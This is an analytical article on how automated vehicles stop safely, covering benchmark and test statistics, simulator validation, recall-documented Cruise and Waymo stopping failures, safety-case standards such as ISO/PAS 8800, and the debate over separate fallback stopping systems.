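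Some scoring methods hide or even reward needless stops. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) tested eight driving models on Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark built on Carla, and found a correlation of 0.97 between its comfort score and the time the car spent standing still. The correlation was only 0.06 for a corrected score based on distance travelled. A developer who tuned a policy to the original score could have made the car stop more often and recorded the change as an improvement.

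Benchmarks are also too short to measure rare false alarms. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours, a tester needs about 3,000 hours without a false alarm. The 160 routes in the detector comparison last at most three minutes each, or at most eight hours in total. A fleet of 4,000 cars drives 3,000 hours in 45 minutes, so a developer could measure false alarms by running the detector on the road without letting it stop the car. Missed stops are harder to count this way, because someone has to establish afterwards that a stop was necessary.

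### What track tests add

On a test track, the brakes, tyres, sensors and computing delays are real. There, a tester can directly check some requirements of UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane while a driver remains available. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It must switch on its hazard lights and slow to a stop, aiming to keep the deceleration demand at or below 4.0 m/s². It must not move off again without manual input.

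A tester can sit in the driver's seat, ignore the request and measure each of these steps, including whether the car stays stopped. But by the time the system issues the request, it has already recognised its limit. To test recognition, the tester has to create the problem, for example by spreading a thin film of water over the camera, and see whether the system issues a request.

The EU rules for fully automated vehicles set the same deceleration aim, but these vehicles have no driver to fall back on, so it matters more that the car itself recognizes when it must stop. A track test can show whether the car detects a disconnected sensor, how far it travels before braking and how hard it brakes. It is hard to judge on an empty track whether the stopping place is safe for other road users.

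Track tests also cover few conditions. Five speeds, three road surfaces, three kinds of light, six faults and four arrangements of traffic make 1,080 combinations. Running each combination once, at 15 minutes per run, would take 270 hours. Testers therefore choose a small selection, and UN Regulation No. 157 leaves the choice of test parameters to the testing body. The 70 track stops with the hydraulic emergency brake covered only three speeds.

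Repeating one track test provides little statistical assurance. After thirty successful stops in a row, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 10 per cent. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take nearly 3,000 successful stops in a row. Manufacturers therefore rely on simulators for most combinations of conditions and use the track partly to check the simulator.

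### When a simulator is credible

The EU regulation allows manufacturers to use simulation as evidence if they show that their simulation tools are credible. They must address five properties: what the tools can represent, how accurately they reproduce measured data, whether the models and code are correct, what skills their users need, and whether the tools suit the intended test. A simulator may therefore be credible for testing only some aspects of a stop.

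Braking is the easier part to validate. Engineers repeat a track test in the simulator and compare the stopping distances, but agreement at one speed does not guarantee agreement at another. If the simulated car brakes at 8 m/s² and the real car at 7.2, the simulated stop is 1.3 metres too short from 50 km/h and 5.4 metres too short from 100 km/h, so a tester who compared only the lower speed might accept the error.

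For a policy that drives from camera images, the simulated images must also reproduce the visual features that affect the network's output. A simulated wet road may look realistic to a person but lack the reflections that cause errors in the real system. Engineers can test this by recreating a recorded street scene in the simulator, running the network on both versions and comparing the trajectories it produces. For the misted camera, they would need to repeat the comparison at several levels of blur.

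*Fail2Drive* describes robustness in Carla as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. Calling it necessary goes too far for a policy trained on real images, which might fail in Carla only because the simulated images look artificial. A failure in the simulator is a good reason to investigate, and repeating the test on a track can help show whether the fault lies in the policy or the simulation.

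Engineers have to repeat the comparison of real and simulated pictures each time the network is retrained, because the result applies only to the version tested. A comparison of braking distances remains valid as long as the car and its brake control stay the same.

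## Incidents in which stopping failed or caused harm

Driverless cars on public roads have met situations that nobody thought to set up in a simulator or on a test track, and some of these have exposed defects in how the cars stop. Many of the best-documented cases come from the United States, where a company that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with the road safety agency NHTSA, even if the remedy is only a software update. In the report, the company describes what its software did.

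### Moving after a stop: the Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. It steered right and braked hard, but still hit the pedestrian before stopping. A moment later it started moving again to pull over out of traffic, dragging the pedestrian forward.

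Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) traces the second movement to the collision detection subsystem, the part of the automated driving system (ADS) that detects a crash and selects the response. In many cases the car would pull over, and in others it would stay put, depending on who else was involved, which part of the car took the impact and how severe the impact seemed. The subsystem wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over. According to Cruise, the same thing could happen after other collisions with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

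The car could brake and did detect a collision, but it misjudged what kind of collision had happened and so gave up a safe standstill. Rules about leaving a minimal risk condition (MRC) might not have helped, because software planning a pullover would not treat the first standstill as its final state. Pulling over is itself meant to reduce risk, so if the car had completed the manoeuvre, a log that recorded only the start and the final stop would have looked like a success.

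A stricter design would hold the car still after any collision until a person had checked around and beneath it. Even a car with just a scraped door would then block its lane, which Cruise's pullover was meant to avoid. But blocking traffic is much less serious than dragging someone under the car, which can happen during a needless pullover. The check would require either a remote view of the space beneath the car or a person at the scene who can look.

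Cruise searched its historical driving data and ran simulations for about three weeks to find out whether the error could recur. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 affected systems drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one such collision every three and a half months to three years. A test programme of a few million miles would probably never have encountered such a collision.

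In response, Cruise updated the collision detection subsystem and stated that a car with the new software would have remained stationary on 2 October. That check is necessary, but it covers only one collision. It does not show how the update handles a cyclist, a child or a person trapped at the side of the car, or how often a car now stays stopped in traffic after a harmless bump.

Cruise entered "not reported" in the field for the cause, and neither filing specifies whether the classifier was a trained network or a set of written rules. Either could make this mistake, because a written rule that infers the side of impact from a few sensor readings would also fail if a person on the ground produced unusual readings.

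### School buses and a stop that ended too soon

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its visual stop signals, and to remain stopped. In autumn 2025, cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why its cars sometimes moved off while waiting for a school bus. The software includes features that keep the car from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had not caused this behaviour until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, the software sometimes determined that a waiting car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear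 the road.

An update to prediction had thus unintentionally changed when the car released a stop. Test results from an earlier version may not hold after such an update. A developer who tested the new predictions only for accuracy could have missed the effect, because it appeared when the predictions interacted with an older feature. To catch it, testers would have had to rerun the school bus scenarios with the complete system for long enough to see whether the car stayed still.

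In Waymo's first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded. Police or school authorities issued 12 citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company installed new software across the affected fleet of 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The software no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo reported no collisions. The case shows the danger of updating one part of a driving system, but it is not a proven failure of a learned component because Waymo did not state whether the changed prediction method was a neural network.

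The violations continued, and one of them had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of an undivided road. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, and nobody was hurt.

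The car stopped correctly, but a human assistant's wrong answer helped to end the stop. Requiring human involvement before a vehicle moves off would therefore not have prevented this incident. The form of the question may also matter. The assistant had to classify the bus, and the car's software then determined that it could go. Asking "may the car pass now?" would at least have made the consequence of the answer clear. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published the account.

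In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the 2025 remedy was adequate. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March. The later incidents show that the update was not enough to keep the cars stationary for school buses, though it may have corrected the error it targeted.

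### Police hand signals

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls, one of which concerned junctions where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says the defect was that cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The two accounts suggest that the car treated an instruction to wait as expired once it lost sight of the officer.

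An emergency stop on a machine avoids this problem by latching, which keeps it engaged until someone resets it. A hand signal has no latch, so the software has to store the order and recognise when the same officer, or another person with authority, cancels it. It also has to handle an officer who walks away without waving anyone on. The car will drive into the junction if it drops the order too soon, and will block the junction until someone intervenes if it keeps the order indefinitely.

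*When Stopping Fails* includes what may be an early example of the same difficulty in its incident table. San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car in 2022 because its headlights were off at night. After the officer walked away, the car moved forward briefly, then stopped again with its hazard lights on.

Testers could check this behaviour on a track by having an actor signal the car to stop, then hiding the actor behind a passing lorry for one, five or twenty seconds to see whether the car stays stopped. They would also need runs in which the actor actually leaves.

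Waymo finished updating its fleet on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The report in Claims Journal does not identify the component that lost track of the instruction or indicate whether it was learned. Press counts of the affected vehicles differ. Rivers gives 4,488, covering Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in an incident register, cites a report that gives 3,871. The lower figure matches the count in a June 2026 recall of fifth-generation systems, so it may have been copied by mistake or may leave out the newer cars. The higher figure fits better with a recall of the whole fleet.

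### Closed lanes, floodwater and the California freeway ban

The other recall of 19 November concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. The cars had to recognise that they could not continue on their intended route, and either stop in time or choose another way. In June, Waymo had already recalled its software for similar behaviour. The earlier entries in the table below come from The Washington Times (2026) and a recall summary, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026); the later ones come from Rivers and Claims Journal.

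| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passes ramp-closure signs and enters a construction zone near Phoenix |
| 19 April | Cars do the same five more times |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| From 16 June | Waymo updates the software to detect construction zones and avoid entering them |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight further incidents in closed lanes |
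| 9 November | Three more |
| Mid-November | California bars Waymo from its freeways; Waymo then stops freeway driving nationwide |

In another incident shortly before the ban, a Waymo car tried to get past a rolling roadblock and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in these roadblocks, California patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back while crews clear the road ahead. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

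Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the spring incidents. The car could fail to recognise the construction zone, or it could give too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the school bus defect, because in both the software gave more weight to a sensible aim than to the reason to stop or stay out. Better perception would not fix this problem, and a test that checked only whether the car had detected the cones would miss it.

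Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. A tester who counted any braking as a correct response would record a success, because the car detects the water and slows down.

Waymo's interim response was to keep its cars away from both floods and freeways. According to NHTSA, it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April. In November it withdrew from freeways while it worked on a remedy. These measures narrow the operational design domain (ODD), but they don't show that the cars have learned to stop properly. The freeway restriction is easier to verify than driving behavior, because an engineer can check that the route planner excludes every freeway without understanding how the car would behave on one. A weather limit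 is weaker because someone has to predict or detect the flood.

None of these filings establishes that a learned component was at fault. Waymo did not describe its software in enough detail to confirm that "failing to recognize the construction zone" was an error in a perception network, though the phrase suggests one.

### Many vehicles stopping at once

One car stopped in a lane is usually a local nuisance, but in 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood. *When Stopping Fails*, citing a California court document, describes them clustered in the lanes of narrow streets, unable to move. Cars also stopped abruptly during a power outage, and other drivers had to swerve around them. In Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over for safety in severe weather, but some stopped where they partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

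These events are structured like the common-cause failures that can disable two emergency stop channels together. Cars in a fleet may run the same software, use the same radio network and depend on the same traffic lights. If an outage or a storm gives one car a reason to stop, it may give every car nearby the same reason.

Simultaneous stops also burden remote staff out of proportion to their number. Suppose an operator needs two minutes to assess and release a stopped car. One operator can handle 48 stops spread over a day, which take 96 minutes in total. If 300 cars stop at once and 30 operators are on duty, each operator has ten cars to release, and the last car waits 20 minutes. The stopped cars also slow traffic, which delays the crews who might move them by hand.

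Cars can also run out of places to stop. A single car on a test track can use any free space at the kerb, but when ten cars look for one on the same street, the first few may take all the spaces and leave the rest in the lane. A successful roadside stop by one car is therefore weak evidence that many can stop at once. Developers could simulate the whole fleet in a real street layout during a radio network or traffic light failure, and count how many cars block a lane and for how long.

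*When Stopping Fails* recommends, for the North Beach incident, that disabled cars pull over to a safe area before stopping. That would help only if the cars could still perceive and steer, and lacked only permission or information. The paper classes the incident as a failure of "control" but gives no technical cause, so it is unclear whether the cars could still drive and whether any learned component contributed.

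### Blocking emergency services

In 2026, a driverless car stopped in the road near the scene of a shooting in Austin that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. The car hit nobody, but it obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to the scene until first responders steered the car away by hand. *When Stopping Fails* uses the case as its main illustration that "stopping is not equivalent to safety".

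The idea of a minimal risk condition arguably depends on everyone else being able to adapt to a stationary vehicle. Ambulance and fire crews often can't, because they have only seconds to act and may have to contact a remote operator or follow a manual procedure before they can move the car. The stop then transfers risk from the vehicle to the people waiting for help, and gives the responders extra work. San Francisco's transport agency has reported driverless cars that blocked fire stations and entered emergency scenes, and others that made unplanned stops in front of buses and trams.

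*When Stopping Fails* recommends that cars recognise people in authority, understand spoken and gestured instructions, and accept guidance from remote staff. These abilities would help a car that can see well but does not understand what is happening. They would also add learned behaviour that needs verifying, including the ability to tell a police officer from a bystander who waves.

However, a blocked lane may do less harm than a car that keeps driving when it cannot see properly. *When Stopping Fails* concedes much of this, accepting that a car with a mechanical failure or sensors degraded by bad weather should stop as soon as possible and wait until someone resolves the problem. The car with the misted camera sees obstacles only within 20 metres. If it keeps driving at 50 km/h, responds to a stationary pedestrian in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 34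 km/h, and avoiding a traffic jam would rarely justify that risk.

But many damaged cars have a third option, which is to continue slowly. At 10 km/h the same car can stop in about 2.4 metres, well within the distance it can see, so it may be able to creep to the next gap at the kerb. A car with no usable forward view cannot do this safely at any speed. The case for stopping at once is therefore strongest when the car cannot see ahead, and weakest when its sensors work but the scene is unfamiliar. Published accounts of the Austin incident do not establish which kind of car was involved. It may have stopped because it was uncertain, yielding to a siren, or waiting for a remote operator's answer.

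In this incident, responders got the car out of the way by steering it themselves. If the emergency stop had locked the wheels until the operator's control room released them, the responders would have needed a tow truck. An emergency stop for cars on public roads should therefore prevent the car's own software from moving it but still allow a firefighter standing next to it to do so. A stop function designed only for dependability could miss this second requirement.

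*When Stopping Fails* supports its argument with a table of eleven "AV stopping incidents", but some of them don't fit the argument well. In four, the car moved when it should have stopped or stayed still. These include the Cruise collision and cases in which cars drove through emergency scenes or away from police officers. One entry in the table concerns a food delivery robot. Elsewhere, the paper mentions a pedestrian pinned under a tyre as a case in which a sudden stop caused more harm. If this is also the Cruise collision, as seems likely, Cruise's filings suggest the opposite, because the car did further harm by moving again after it first stopped.

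A stopped car can still cause harm, for example by blocking an ambulance. The table includes only stops that caused trouble, so it is not evidence that driverless cars stop too readily.

### What incident records leave out

Incident records rarely include the number of times the same thing could have happened. Waymo received 12 citations for the school bus defect. If its cars had met 1,200 stopped buses in that period, that would be one citation per hundred encounters, and if they had met 120,000, one per ten thousand. The first rate would suggest that the cars could not reliably wait for a bus, while the second might compare well with human drivers. Waymo reviewed rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but its filing gives neither those rates nor its own. In the 2026 review, NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents", but Bot Mutiny points out that the total is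 hidden from the public.

Crash statistics do not fill this gap, because they leave out stopping failures that involve no crash. Waymo says that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. That figure would not include the known school bus violations and closed-lane entries, none of which involved a crash, or an ambulance that had to wait.

Whether an incident is recorded depends heavily on who was watching. School buses in Austin carry cameras that film vehicles passing their stop arms, so a failure there leaves evidence, while a car that moves off too early from an unmarked crossing usually leaves none. News coverage also directs official attention. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the first school bus investigation, lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. Recorded incidents can therefore increase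 because the cars got worse, the fleet grew or more people were looking. The table in *When Stopping Fails* also draws five of its eleven entries from a single legislative hearing, and one of those, about a car that drove away from police, may be the headlight incident counted a second time.

Operators also control much of the evidence about causes. *When Stopping Fails* notes that the dragging of the pedestrian in San Francisco was not fully disclosed at first. The paper sorts its incidents into failures of perception, planning and control, but it relies on news reports and public documents, without the vehicles' internal data.

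The recall filings give more detail, but they describe what a function did and not how its developers built it. "Changes to the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents" could mean a retrained network, a new network or an edited rule. To tell which, an investigator would need the software versions from before and after the change, the sensor recordings and the ability to replay the event with one component altered at a time. Without that access, no one can determine from the public record whether a learned component caused any of these failures.

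## Safety cases and the dispute over a separate stopping system

A developer seeking approval for the car with the misted camera could offer hazard ratings, a failure rate for the stop circuit, a proof about a monitor, test results and a service record. None of these alone shows that the car stops safely, so the developer connects them in a safety case. This is usually a tree with one claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it that together would establish the top claim, and evidence at the end of each branch.

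### Joining the evidence

Suppose the top claim is that the car will stop for a blurred camera before it can hit anyone. One branch covers detecting the blur and another covers stopping the car. In the worst case for the earlier fault tree, the image monitor misses one blurred scene in 100 and the policy keeps driving after every miss. If the stop hardware also fails once in 10,000 demands, the car fails to stop about 1.01 per cent of the time. Hardware ten times as reliable would lower that figure only to 1.001 per cent, so better evidence about the hardware adds almost nothing to the safety case until the monitor improves.

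The branches of a safety case also have to describe the same car with the same settings. Gentle braking lowers the hazard rating and hard braking shortens the following distance the car needs, so a safety case that bases its hazard rating on a gentle stop and its following distance on a hard one is inconsistent, even if both pieces of evidence are sound. It is also inconsistent if the developer measures missed stops at a sensitive detector setting and needless stops at a less sensitive one.

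UL 4600, the standard on safety cases, lets developers choose the design, the tests and the pass marks. It also has them track safety performance indicators, measurements that would reveal a false claim in the safety case once the vehicle is in service. One indicator for stopping could be the share of minimal risk manoeuvres that end in a traffic lane. If the share is one in ten in the safety case but three in ten in the fleet, the claim is wrong even if nobody has crashed.

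ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of complete automated driving systems, according to chip maker NVIDIA's safety report. Its scope therefore includes how a missed detection in one component affects the vehicle's stop. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the learned component itself.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for a learned component

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI, the British standards body, using a network that finds and classifies road signs in camera images. A safety analysis of the vehicle first sets the number of stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins divides this by the number of signs the vehicle will encounter to get an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Because the camera captures each sign in many successive frames, the final requirements apply to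 single frames.

| Requirement on the network | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Detect a stop sign in its correct location in 95% of frames when it is within 80 metres | Missed stop |
| Report no stop sign in more than 99% of frames where none exists on the planned path | Needless stop |
| Place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position | Stopping for a sign meant for other traffic |

The 80 metres leave a reasonable margin. A car travelling at about 84 km/h can stop within that distance if it responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s².

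The 95 per cent figure is harder to interpret. A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, which gives about 58 frames at ten frames a second. If the errors are scattered, the network misses each sign in about three frames and the car still has plenty of chances to recognise it. But a network that missed one sign in twenty in every frame, perhaps because of stickers or graffiti, and always recognised the others would also score 95 per cent. A tester therefore has to count missed signs as well as missed frames.

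At ten frames a second, an error rate of 1 per cent allows up to 360 false detections an hour. The car cannot brake for each one, so Hawkins has the system architect specify how many frames must show a sign before the car acts. Waiting for more frames removes brief errors but not persistent ones, such as an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in every frame. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 1.4 metres during each extra frame.

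ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to define the input space. Hawkins divides this definition into the conditions on the road and the technical properties of the images, such as size and resolution. A picture from the misted camera could meet the technical requirements but fall outside the defined road conditions. The developer then needs training and test data that represent the defined space. For this network, the data would include signs at different distances, in different light and partly hidden.

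If the network meets its requirements in only part of that space, its developers must report the limit to the team responsible for the vehicle, which can respond by changing the system's architecture. In Hawkins' example, a pre-processing step may reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that show camera damage, and the rejection could trigger a move to a safe state. The image monitor for the misted camera would be a change of this kind. Hawkins builds the assurance argument alongside this work, adding a fragment at each phase, and leaves hardware faults to a separate analysis.

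A sign detector suits this method because a person can look at a frame and judge whether the network's output is correct. The driver-assistance company Mobileye points out that driving decisions have no such ground truth, since two people may disagree about whether a car should have yielded. A developer would have to decide what the car should do in each scene before writing frame-by-frame requirements for an end-to-end policy.

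*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* identifies two further gaps in ISO/PAS 8800. The specification assumes that someone has already converted an acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for its components, and it recommends the same methods at every integrity level.

### From a crash rate to a target for one stop

The framework provides the missing conversion. It grew out of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The figures below illustrate the method and are not BMW's own safety data.

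The starting point is a "positive risk balance", meaning that the system must injure fewer people than human drivers would in the same conditions. In the example, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour. The system's rate must be lower than this by a safety factor, counting only the crashes that the system causes.

Developers then divide the permitted risk among scenarios. In one of them, the car ahead steers round a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car suddenly has to brake for it. This happens once every 50 hours. A car that does not react always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. If the developers allow this scenario one death per billion hours, the highest acceptable probability of failing to react is

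*p* = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

or one failure in two million encounters. ISO 26262 rates the same hazard ASIL B, the second-lowest of its four levels. A developer who followed only the ASIL could easily underestimate how well the perception has to work.

Some scenarios need no stop function. The framework estimates that a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead about six times in a billion hours. Even if the car never reacted, falling trees would add only 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours, so the developers accept the risk and write no requirement for them.

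For the partly blocked lane, the framework simulates 100,000 encounters with randomly drawn speeds, positions and sensor errors. It estimates 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios combined. Shortening the time each sensor takes to confirm an obstacle would help but cause more false braking, and lowering the system's top speed would make it much less useful. The developers instead limit how much faster the car may travel than traffic in the next lane, which makes the necessary stop easier without improving the detector.

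### How many trials a target takes

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent stop demand, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* demands is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true probability is below *p*, a tester needs enough flawless demands to bring that chance down to 5 per cent, which takes

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*.

The same rule applies to failures per hour.

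| Target | Required without a single failure |
|---|---|
| Below 1 failure in 1,000 stop demands | About 3,000 demands |
| Below 1 failure in 2 million encounters | About 6 million encounters |
| Below 10⁻⁸ failures per hour | About 300 million hours |

One failure raises the first figure from 3,000 to about 4,750, and two raise it to about 6,300. The demands must also be independent and resemble those the car will meet in service. Three thousand repeats of one braking test give little evidence of how the car will stop on other roads or in other weather.

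In the BMW-derived framework, the rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour is inferred from ISO 26262 for ASIL D hardware. A fleet of 4,000 cars driving 12 hours a day would need 17 years to accumulate 300 million hours. Even for the easiest target in the table, the same fleet would need about 20 months to encounter 3,000 demands if there were one per 10,000 hours.

The framework instead estimates the failure probability by adding one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials, then dividing the first by the second. With 998 flawless trials, the estimate is one in 1,000. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is no higher than that would take about three times as many trials. The estimate is an average over all the failure probabilities that could have produced the result, assuming every value was equally likely before testing. After the 998 trials, the true probability could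 still be as high as three in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. A safety case has to state which of the two figures it uses.

### What survives retraining

Retraining interrupts these counts. If the developer of the 4,000-car fleet releases a new policy every month, each version drives about 1.4 million hours. A month without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 200 times the target. To add the hours of earlier versions, the developer must argue that the new version behaves like them, and that argument would have failed for Waymo's school bus release of August 2025.

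Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye made a similar argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They estimated that proving an acceptable fatality rate would take about a billion hours of driving, which would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software.

Developers can test a new version much faster by replaying stored recordings than by driving it. This works well for perception, because the network's output doesn't affect where obstacles are in a recording. It works less well for a driving policy, because braking earlier would change what the camera captures next, and a recording can't reflect that change. A test set also becomes less informative as developers reuse it and tune the network to it. The BMW-derived framework therefore recommends restricting developers' access to the validation data.

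Evidence about an unchanged stop circuit remains valid after the driving policy is retrained, because the failure rates of the circuit's contacts and processors and the time it takes to cut the motor's torque do not depend on the policy's parameters. An engineer still has to check that the new network does not put a heavier load on any chip or power supply that the circuit shares with it.

A new driving policy can also change how often the car needs its stop circuit. Suppose the circuit fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the car needs it once every 10,000 hours under the old policy. The car then misses a stop because the circuit failed once every 100 million hours. If the car needs the circuit once every 1,000 hours under the new policy, it misses stops for this reason ten times as often.

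### The case for a separate system

One way to address the problem of retraining is to have a separate, simpler system guarantee the stop. NVIDIA's documents largely support this approach, although the company also develops an end-to-end driving model called Alpamayo. Marco Pavone, who leads autonomous-vehicle research at NVIDIA, said that systems developed end to end "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". The company's DRIVE AV software therefore has two stacks, which NVIDIA describes as a safety-certified perception and planning stack and the end-to-end model.

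A diagram in the product brief for Halos, NVIDIA's safety system, shows how the two could work together. In the diagram, safety guardrails and checks for anomalies and uncertainty lead either to a validated end-to-end plan or to a fallback plan. Self Driving Cars 360, in what appears to be a copy of NVIDIA's text, describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions. The reason it gives is that regulators require more than human-level driving performance.

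Mobileye also avoids placing generative models "in the safety loop", according to its *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026). A slow system uses a vision-language model to interpret complicated scenes and advise the planner, while a fast system contains the safety layer and keeps control of the car.

In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, also object to relying on imitation. They point out that most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely, so a network trained to predict what people do will learn the rolling stop instead of the correct full stop. They acknowledge that rewards during training can correct this kind of error in language models, and rewarding full stops could do the same here, but a written rule can require the stop directly.

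*SafetyNet* (2021) tested a separate fallback layer that checks each trajectory from a learned planner and replaces it if, for example, it leaves the road, touches another road user's predicted path or requires impossible steering. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95 per cent and uncomfortable braking by 92 per cent. Collisions stayed close to zero however mature the learned planner was, which suggests that developers could retrain the planner and keep most of the protection.

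However, the fallback layer needs predictions of where others will go, so it can be no more reliable than the software that supplies them. NVIDIA's separate stack raises the same issue. The company's safety report describes driving software that runs more than 20 neural networks at once. The certificates listed in the report cover the operating system, chips and development processes, but they do not show that the car will recognise a pedestrian.

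### The case for making the learned system good enough

The opposing argument is that the difficulty lies in determining when and where to stop, since stopping itself is easy. The BMW-derived framework makes part of this argument by comparing lane-keeping assistants with systems that drive without a driver watching. A lane-keeping assistant can turn the wheel dangerously, but a simple limit on steering force, which works without any data about the road, prevents the worst outcome, and the driver can correct the remaining errors. When the driver is no longer watching, no equally simple device can cover those errors, so safety depends heavily on every component that detects danger.

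Bansal and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty by giving the backup controller a smaller task. The framework instead makes the perception reliable enough. Its example uses three sensor channels, each with its own neural network, and only the distance checks and the vote between channels are simple.

ISO 26262 lets a developer meet an ASIL D requirement with two independent parts built to ASIL B, but only if each part meets the original requirement by itself. A camera channel that occasionally misses an obstacle does not meet it, so the framework keeps all three channels at the full level. By the same reasoning, adding a stop system that cannot recognise every situation that calls for a stop does not let a developer relax the requirements on the learned driver.

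This view is strongest when the vehicle has to understand the scene to stop safely, for example to choose between a bus lane and a hospital entrance. It is weaker when someone presses a stop button or the computer fails, because the need to stop is then obvious and a learned decision only adds another way to fail. Supporters also have to explain how they would show that the learned system is good enough, because no proof so far covers a production-size policy.

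A company that builds an end-to-end driving network does not necessarily hold this view, because the network's design does not reveal how the company guarantees a stop. NVIDIA, for example, builds such a network and puts separate checks around it. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz label Tesla "camera only" and "end-to-end", and Waymo "lidar-centric", in a comparison that promotes their own product. Wayve, a British company, also develops end-to-end driving software. These labels do not establish that Tesla or Wayve relies on the network alone to decide when to stop.

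### The case for judging the whole vehicle

Another way to assess safety is to count crashes on the road, regardless of the vehicle's architecture. Crashes injure people whether they begin in a network, a monitor or a relay, and a service record includes interactions that no analyst predicted. Waymo's claim of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers is evidence of this kind.

Publishing that figure does not mean Waymo considers it sufficient, and the company recalled its software over how its vehicles behaved around school buses, though it had not reported a related collision.

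Mobileye accepts part of the argument. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, require a self-driving system to fail no more often than human drivers do. They consider this insufficient because the human average includes drunk drivers and people who text while driving, so a car could match it and still take risks that no careful driver would. They therefore also require that unreasonable risk be eliminated and that the manufacturer disclose which risks it considers unreasonable.

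The BMW-derived framework also uses the human crash rate as its target, but it rejects test driving alone as a way to show that a vehicle meets it. It calls this approach the "approval trap" because a manufacturer would need a large fleet and many years of driving before it could show that the vehicle was safe enough to release.

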